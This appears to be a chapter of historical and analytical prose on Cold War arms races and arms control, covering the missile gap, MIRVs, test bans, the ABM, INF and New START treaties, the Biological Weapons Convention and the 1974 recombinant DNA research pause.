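The two models lead to opposite advice, since a government in a spiral should conciliate and one facing an aggressor should stand firm. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lists conditions that favour firmness: the other state is an aggressor and knows it, its claims are illegitimate, or the concessions it wants would make it stronger. Jervis observes that arguments about these models are mostly about a particular rival's intentions. Those intentions can be impossible to establish even decades later, when the records are open.

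An escalating exchange of threats does not prove that the spiral model applies. Japan and the United States grew more hostile during the 1930s, but Jervis thinks their quarrel mostly revealed aims that were incompatible all along. Still, he believes that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Richard Perle, later an American defence official, argued that if in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms, because if the Soviets proved peaceful it would only have wasted money. That reasoning leaves out that a peaceful but frightened Soviet Union might build up its own arms in response.

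### Four kinds of security dilemma

How much one state's precautions frighten another depends partly on the weapons available. Jervis asked whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence. The rival can answer those 50 cents with 25, and the responses soon become negligible. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the next responses are four dollars and then eight. This is Richardson's stability condition, and the cost of offsetting a rival's spending helps explain the size of k and l.

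Offence can also have the advantage in the sense that it pays to strike first. European leaders before 1914 believed that it did. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the belief made them react sharply to each other's budgets, so Jervis is not surprised that Richardson's equations fit those years.

When states can tell the two kinds of force apart, a peaceful state can buy protection without alarming its neighbours. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

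| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm fast and may strike first. Europe in 1914 came close. | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can all be fairly secure if they are patient. Most of history. |
| **Forces can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions by what they buy, but attack may still pay. | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

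Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. Each side deters attack by being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation, so a system that protects cities threatens the other side's security. A land-based missile looks the same whether it is meant for retaliation or for destroying enemy missiles before they are launched. Submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate for most military targets and could not find enemy submarines. Jervis argued that if both sides relied on them, one side could build more without the other needing to respond.

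He acknowledged two objections. Allies might treat the number of missiles as a measure of resolve, and a government might plan for a limited nuclear war in which numbers mattered. Either belief could restart the race even if both sides' submarines were safe.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States did not successfully test an ICBM over its full range until November 1958. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet programme might already be a crash effort, and some officials feared a "missile gap", in which a large Soviet force could destroy American bombers on the ground. A history published by the CIA (1975) attributes the long dispute over Soviet missiles to a huge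 "information gap".

In early 1960 a group of intelligence officers from several agencies looked for places where the Soviets had deployed ICBMs. They found only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimate had predicted 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year and 140 to 200 a year later. The agencies set up a permanent group to keep looking. Their forecasts for 1961 still differed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record the competing predictions made in 1960, shown here with the agencies' joint estimate of September 1961.

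| | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers (September) | 75–125 launchers |

The new estimate followed months of better intelligence, including photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text published by the Office of the Historian, explains the low number. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few while developing a better one. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the force at about 50 launchers.

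The same estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of targets in Europe. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later argued that the missile gap had been only an ICBM gap, because American forecasters had underestimated shorter-range missiles by roughly as much as they overestimated ICBMs.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was one of the analysts who believed in the missile gap. In the summer of 1958 he joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalled working 70-hour weeks among colleagues who felt they were literally trying to save the world. He did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. He thought the country was "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent".

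Ellsberg remembered the 1961 estimate as four Soviet ICBMs at a single site, against about 40 American ones. The September document gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but says the Soviets might have been able to fire only a token salvo. Either figure undermined the studies he had been working on. He concluded that the Soviet leaders had passed up their only chance to acquire a force that could disarm the United States, and were therefore probably not bent on world conquest.

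That last step goes further than the evidence. The Soviets may have held back because their missile was clumsy, and according to the estimate, they still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. But Ellsberg was right that a government planning an early surprise attack would probably have built more of the missiles it had.

Several parties gained from the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he gained influence because the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force, which made the highest forecasts, also wanted the most missiles, from 2,400 to 10,000 according to a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for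 money, made the lowest forecasts. Self-interest seems to explain part of this, but honest error under great uncertainty must explain much of the overestimate, because the CIA had no stake in missile budgets and still predicted 150.

The United States did not cancel its build-up when the gap disappeared. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had held the number well below what the Air Force wanted, and all the politically important alternatives were larger. Meanwhile, Soviet strength was growing slowly. In a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, American agencies expected the Soviets to have 205 to 235 operational ICBM launchers by mid-1964. The Americans were partly insuring themselves against a future Soviet build-up, but for several years they were responding mainly to their own forecasts of Soviet strength.

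In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech that Ellsberg had helped to shape. The speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and he needed another way to narrow the gap, which was probably one of his reasons for sending medium-range missiles to Cuba the following year. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons, but they thought Moscow was "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs, roughly 50% more than the United States.

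### McNamara's momentum and Wohlstetter's numbers

McNamara drew a general lesson from these years in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), given in San Francisco on 18 September. He said that each side's preparations triggered reactions on the other. He also said that American planners had to assume the worst plausible case about Soviet forces, and admitted that better information about Soviet plans would have led to a smaller arsenal. By his count, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, while 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

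McNamara also warned of a "mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry". Once a weapon worked well, he said, people in many places would press the government to buy far more of it than it needed. Unlike action and reaction, this kind of pressure could exist without a rival. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence against China, after years of resisting demands for a large system against the Soviet Union.

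Wohlstetter disputed this whole account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974), published in the journal Foreign Policy. He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the predicted dates. Most of the predictions were too low. He used the secretaries' annual statements instead of secret intelligence because the statements gave precise numbers, which the secretaries used to justify their own programmes. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its peak of 1956–61.

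Wohlstetter argued that even an exaggerated threat need not produce a spiral, because a government may decide that a response would be futile. McNamara had used that argument against a large missile defence. Wohlstetter also mocked a 1958 study's scenario in which the Soviets built 50,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then built half a million to destroy those. At the going price, half a million missiles would have cost more than the American economy produced in a year. Governments also have to pay for other things, but Richardson's equations contain no budget limit beyond the vague idea of fatigue.

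These numbers are serious evidence against the claim that Americans always overestimate. But they do not cover the missile gap, because Wohlstetter's forecasts begin in 1962, after the most important overestimates and after the United States had started building Minuteman. He regarded the gap as a brief exception, but it had influenced the size of the force McNamara was defending in 1967.

Falling American spending does not refute Richardson's model in general either. In the stable example above, suppose A starts with 20 units and B with none. A's arms fall and B's rise until both have 10. Stable action and reaction can therefore move the two sides in opposite directions when one starts far ahead, although Wohlstetter said there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions". His data are evidence against an accelerating race, the kind many of his opponents had described.

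The best-known reply came from Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by his grandson Paul S. Warnke (2019), explains that the elder Warnke did not dispute the figures. In "Apes on a Treadmill" (1975), he argued that neither country would benefit from more nuclear weapons, whichever was building faster. He wanted the United States to suspend many of its new programmes and continue holding back if the Soviets froze their own build-up. Wohlstetter's readers could reasonably answer that the Soviets had kept building while American spending fell.

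In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed. But he noted that each superpower treated the other as its main opponent and followed the details of that opponent's weapons almost desperately. That suggests a loose connection between the two programmes, much less mechanical than the one in Richardson's model. Another problem with measuring the competition by budgets was that a cheap technical change could make existing missiles far more dangerous.

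### Multiple-warhead missiles

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them one by one towards different targets. Space engineers had built similar stages to put several satellites into orbit with one rocket.

The best-known reason for putting MIRVs on missiles was to overwhelm missile defences. If each missile carries three warheads, a defender needs at least three times as many interceptors. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and some American analysts thought that another network, first seen near Tallinn in Estonia, was the start of a nationwide system. The Tallinn network turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. These analysts did overestimate the threat, but Wohlstetter counted missiles and bombers, not defences, so his count did not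 capture the error.

The United States put its first MIRVed missiles into service in 1970, two years before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted both countries' defences. The treaty removed much of the original case for MIRVs, but deployment continued. By the mid-1970s American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). Supporters now described MIRVs as insurance in case the Soviets broke out of the treaty, and as a way to cover more targets. In 1944, the atomic bomb project had likewise continued without a German rival because it had acquired another purpose.

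In *Making the MIRV* (1975), the political scientist Ted Greenwood reconstructed the decisions behind the programme and found no single cause. Air Force planners wanted to hit more military targets, while the Navy wanted its submarine missiles to get through Soviet defences. McNamara could offer the services more warheads while refusing them more missiles, and the engineers found the technical problem interesting. The Soviet defences strengthened the case, but the programme had so many supporters with different aims that it could have gone ahead without any one of them.

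A simple calculation shows why MIRVs made the competition less stable. Suppose each side wants 400 land-based missiles to survive an attack, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an even chance of destroying the missile inside. If every missile has one warhead, each side needs 400 missiles plus half the number its rival has, and both can stop at 800. If every missile carries three warheads aimed at three different silos, each side needs 400 plus one and a half times its rival's number, and no pair of numbers can satisfy both requirements. In Jervis's terms, the advantage has shifted from defence to offence, and he warned that relying on MIRVed ICBMs could recreate the most dangerous of his four cases. Both countries also had missile submarines that could retaliate, so the danger was smaller than in this example.

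The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in 1974, so the American lead lasted about four years. Podvig writes that the Soviets were soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and that some American analysts predicted as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The actual total was less than half that. Soviet missiles were generally larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, so over time MIRVs helped the Soviets most in ICBMs, the category that worried Washington.

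Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He did not say that he would have stopped the programme, or that the Soviets would have agreed to a ban. But he had helped to decide on a type of weapon that would eventually threaten his own country's missiles. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 new MX missiles, each carrying ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets would not know where to aim.

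### Domestic explanations

Herbert York, who had directed Pentagon research and the Livermore laboratory, blamed his own country for much of the arms race. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he argued that the United States had usually set the pace, partly because it was richer and technically stronger. He also blamed "hard-sell technologists", who promoted ingenious weapons by exaggerating the dangers of doing without them. His account carries weight because he had worked among these people and approved some of their projects. But it is incomplete, since his own history of the hydrogen bomb includes a Soviet programme that did not result from American salesmanship.

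Missile accuracy offers a more precise test of whether technology has a momentum of its own. The first American ICBMs were expected to miss their targets by a mile or more, while those of the 1980s could land within a few hundred feet. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, interviewed many of the people responsible for this improvement. He concluded that it was not the natural course of engineering, though it was steady enough to look that way.

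Accuracy improved where organisations wanted it and paid for it. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built its reputation on ever better guidance instruments, and the Air Force wanted accurate missiles to hit Soviet silos. The Navy office that developed the first submarine missiles cared more about getting them to sea on time, since they were meant for cities, which are large enough to hit with less accuracy. Airlines navigated with closely related instruments but wanted them to be cheap and reliable. Civilian engineers had much the same physics available, but the accuracy of their systems levelled off at what customers considered good enough.

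MacKenzie described the idea of a natural path as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and officials expected rivals to improve their guidance, so they funded better guidance themselves, and the results confirmed the expectation. Such a programme can still be hard to stop, because the other side's engineers share the expectation and it may therefore be accurate.

### If one side stops

The theories differ most in what they imply about a country that stops unilaterally. Under Richardson's equations, its rival keeps building for a time and then levels off. In the runaway example, if B freezes its arms after two years, when each side has 64 units, A continues to 138 and stops there because the threat it reacts to is no longer growing. B's freeze ends the race but leaves B with less than half of A's arms.

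| Explanation | What the rival does |
|---|---|
| Richardson's equations | Continues for a while, then levels off |
| Spiral model | Relaxes once it believes the stop is genuine, and may reduce its own arms |
| Deterrence model | Presses ahead and demands more |
| Jervis's four cases | A peaceful rival slows if its own forces are safe and it can see that the other's are defensive |
| Domestic explanations | Continues much as before, until its own budgets or politics change |

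The Soviet decision of about 1958 to deploy very few ICBMs came close to a unilateral stop. The Americans carried on, but Khrushchev did his best to hide the decision and they did not know about it for three years, so their actions after 1961 are better evidence of what drove them. They built a force several times larger than the Soviet one, which fits the domestic explanations and McNamara's worst-case planning better than a reaction to actual Soviet strength.

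The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, and the Soviets passed its total and kept going. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." This supports the deterrence model or a domestic explanation of Soviet behaviour. However, the Americans were about to multiply the warheads on their missiles, so a Soviet planner had little reason to think the American buildup had stopped. Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber in 1977 was also only a partial cut, because he chose to put cruise missiles on older bombers instead.

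None of these episodes tested how a rival would respond to a halt that was both visible and complete. Warnke's proposal would have come closer to such a test, and the risk was modest because the United States already had several times as many weapons as it needed to deter an attack. Warnke became Carter's chief arms negotiator in 1977, but the United States never adopted the plan.

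## Attempts to limit weapons and research, 1958–2026

In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. It was the first time the nuclear powers had jointly halted any part of the arms race. Later attempts at restraint covered missile defences, whole classes of missile, biological weapons and, in 1974, a branch of academic research. Some lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while party to the treaty banning such weapons.

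### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just completed an intense series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain stopped too. The Americans were about to begin their own series, and the timing infuriated President Eisenhower. But fear of radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular around the world, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the United States looked militaristic. The Pentagon wanted to continue testing, but a panel under Hans Bethe thought the United States would soon lead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a halt would preserve its advantage.

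McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a halt to nuclear testing that would have kept it in second place. State Department analysts suspected at the time that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Burr and Montford (2003) published the analysts' memo in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

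That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and reported that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower then agreed to stop testing at the end of October. The approaching deadline sped up testing. The Americans enlarged one series of tests and added another. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October, then two more in early November, and Eisenhower chose to overlook those two.

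The last American tests seemed to show that underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser put the limit for identifying them at about 20 kilotons. The United States therefore wanted more inspections, and the Soviets accused it of going back on the agreed science. The American analysis was wrong because an Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but the office's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. By the early 1960s the Americans were asking for 20 inspections a year and might have settled for five or six, but the Soviets never offered more than three.

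The formal moratorium ran out at the end of 1959, but both sides still refrained from testing. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. But Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that the main military argument for testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests, rather than what the United States would gain from its own.

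In June 1961 Khrushchev met President Kennedy in Vienna, threatened Western access to Berlin and insisted on his limit of three inspections. Kennedy began looking for a way to leave the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". Khrushchev, whose own military wanted to test, resumed testing first, on 1 September. The Americans followed two weeks later, and in 1961 and 1962 the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons. Design work had continued during the moratorium, so both sides probably had plenty of untested ideas when it ended.

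### The price of inspection

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so he had a reason to keep them out even if he never meant to cheat. The same problem had troubled the negotiators of the Baruch Plan, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory on it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that fear of cheating can't explain arms races by itself, because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting its rival inspect, though a close enough inspection may also show the rival where to attack.

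In their model, state B may arm in secret, while state A watches and can respond with force or its own build-up. For a deal to work, A must see enough to make cheating unprofitable for B, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Suppose a secret programme costs B one unit a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, and that success would leave B 50 units better off than being caught. A year of cheating then gains B 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units on average, before counting the possible loss of the deal, which is worth 10 units to B. B loses the deal if the programme succeeds, because A will then see the new weapon, or if it fails but A detects it. If A detects a programme that has not succeeded with probability t, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9t) × 10 = 1 + 9t units. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when this loss is at least 4 units, so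 A needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a programme in any year.

If satellites and spies give A that chance, the two states need no inspectors. Otherwise, B must let inspectors in, and agreement depends on what else they would find. When B keeps its weapons secrets and its other secrets in the same buildings, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal a violation immediately, and A could respond as it would have without a deal. That is too optimistic if A's readiness declines while the deal lasts, because A may then fear a breakout even if it is sure to notice one. The Soviet decision to resume testing was public, but the first American tests after the moratorium were still hastily assembled and produced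 little useful data.

In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, nobody eased the tension between verifying disarmament and protecting the security of the inspected government. The United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, yet it continued to obstruct the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the threat that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein's own security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security.

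Saddam discussed this danger with his officials, and the Americans later captured recordings of those discussions. Senior officials in Washington took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think full inspection would have prevented the war. That is less certain, because Iraq intended to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

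### Limits that outsiders could check

The easiest way to avoid the trade-off is to limit only what a rival can see from outside. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

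After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a nuclear test ban but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Negotiators finished the text in under two weeks.

Kennedy also hoped the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would obstruct China's nuclear programme. This fits the argument in *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. China and France refused to sign the treaty, and China exploded its first bomb the next year.

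The treaty ended most of the fallout, which, by a tentative official estimate from 2001, may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. It did much less to slow the arms race. Kennedy accepted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's conditions on continued testing to win their support, and the superpowers then carried out well over a thousand underground tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons because underground tests cost much more. Some underground tests technically violated the treaty by leaking radioactive material across borders, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other for it in public.

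Governments agreed on a complete test ban in 1996. By then, monitoring had improved enough to detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability. The ban has never come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

Satellites made the next agreement possible because they let each superpower check the other's compliance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty to bring fewer arms, a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union. The administration would have struggled to persuade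 its own hawks without the prospect of an advantage.

Monitoring of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked well enough to catch a Soviet violation. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviets denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty ended because the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against countries such as North Korea.

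The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. But both countries kept reducing their arsenals for years after 2002, so the withdrawal did not set off the immediate race its critics had feared.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

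Negotiators found a way to ease the tension over inspection in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets.

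In the second round the Americans asked for permanent access to only one missile factory. They also designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go undetected. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

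Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

### New START and what has replaced it

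New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. As Kroenig and Marine point out in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026), the world now has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

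Russia offered to keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Washington never formally answered, according to Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

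On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and announced no arms control talks. That morning Trump had said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". China's position may have softened in one respect. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that President Xi did not repeat the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any negotiation. As of early December, the expired treaty has no replacement beyond this promise to talk.

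Jeffrey Lewis proposes that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents each simply pledge to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the others do. By his count, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, in 2022, and China has about 490. No country would have to dismantle anything, and none would have to admit inspectors because satellites can count missiles and bombers. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could continue towards parity, and Lewis presents it only as a way to gain time.

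Some American conservatives doubt that agreements with such rivals are worth having. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability and its opponents want to overturn it. But the Soviet Union was an adversary of the United States when it signed the ABM Treaty, and the treaty still held for 30 years. A paper from the think tank NIPP (2026) makes the related complaint that Washington tolerates violations to protect the arms control process. The history of biological weapons gives this complaint more support.

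### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle, and American nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so the United States had reason not to show poorer countries how useful they might be. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of its main biological weapons laboratory became a cancer research centre.

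The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Verification would have been difficult in any case, because the same fermenters can produce vaccines or anthrax.

Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. A plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax in one wartime production run.

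In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons, at first found this plausible. In the 1990s he led a team that showed most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

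The Soviets did not match Nixon's restraint on biological weapons, but their response is weak evidence about whether unilateral restraint works. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues were sure the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American double agents encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Even so, the United States lost little by stopping, because its security had never depended on these weapons.

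Countries later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating and expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research. These objections reflect a direct conflict between Coe and Vaynman's two requirements.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists arranged one well-known pause in research themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new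 toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules for everyone it funded.

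As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on a handful of public funders. The scientists knew each other, and journal editors or funding committees would have noticed a forbidden result. The scientists also gave up little, since the pause lasted seven months and left most of the field open. Berg later doubted that scientists could repeat such a pause in a field where companies do much of the research.

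Competition soon began to strain the rules. In early 1977 a San Francisco team racing others to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified piece.

Some critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened. Other critics thought the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. The historian Susan Wright argued that by treating it as a matter of laboratory safety, the scientists kept control of the issue and left out how the technology would be used. The organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda, just as Biopreparat began applying genetic engineering to them.

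### Conditions for restraint

| | What it limited | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests | From outside, with doubts about small underground tests | Soviet Union resumed after 34 months |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests above ground, under water and in space | From outside | Still in force; testing moved underground |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | United States withdrew after 30 years |
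| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Satellites and inspectors | Eliminated 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2011 | Deployed long-range weapons | Satellites and inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No agreed means | Still in force; Soviet Union violated it from the start |
| DNA pause, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Colleagues, journals and funders | Safety rules replaced it after seven months |

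The nuclear limits that lasted covered things rivals could monitor, either from outside or through inspections that revealed little else. McDonnell, who compared the moratorium with two other Cold War negotiations, adds that cooperation lasts longer when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other and leaders think years ahead. One of his cases, the bargain behind the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, met both conditions because its main effect was to restrain third countries.

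The parties also gave up fairly little by holding back, usually because they had another way to get what they wanted. After 1963 they could test underground, and after 1972 they could add warheads to their missiles. In stag hunt terms, a country with such an alternative loses less if its rival cheats, but the alternative also reduces what the agreement achieves. It also helped that only two or three governments made each of the nuclear agreements. Both INF and New START became harder to sustain as China's forces grew.

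Seven well-known cases are a weak basis for general rules, especially when the same two governments dominate most of them. The favourable conditions also tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. In 1987 Soviet missile factories held much the same secrets as in 1983, but Gorbachev was now in power and relations were improving. Coe and Vaynman say the trade-off had become milder, but they judge this largely from what officials believed at the time, and better relations may have produced both that belief and the treaty.

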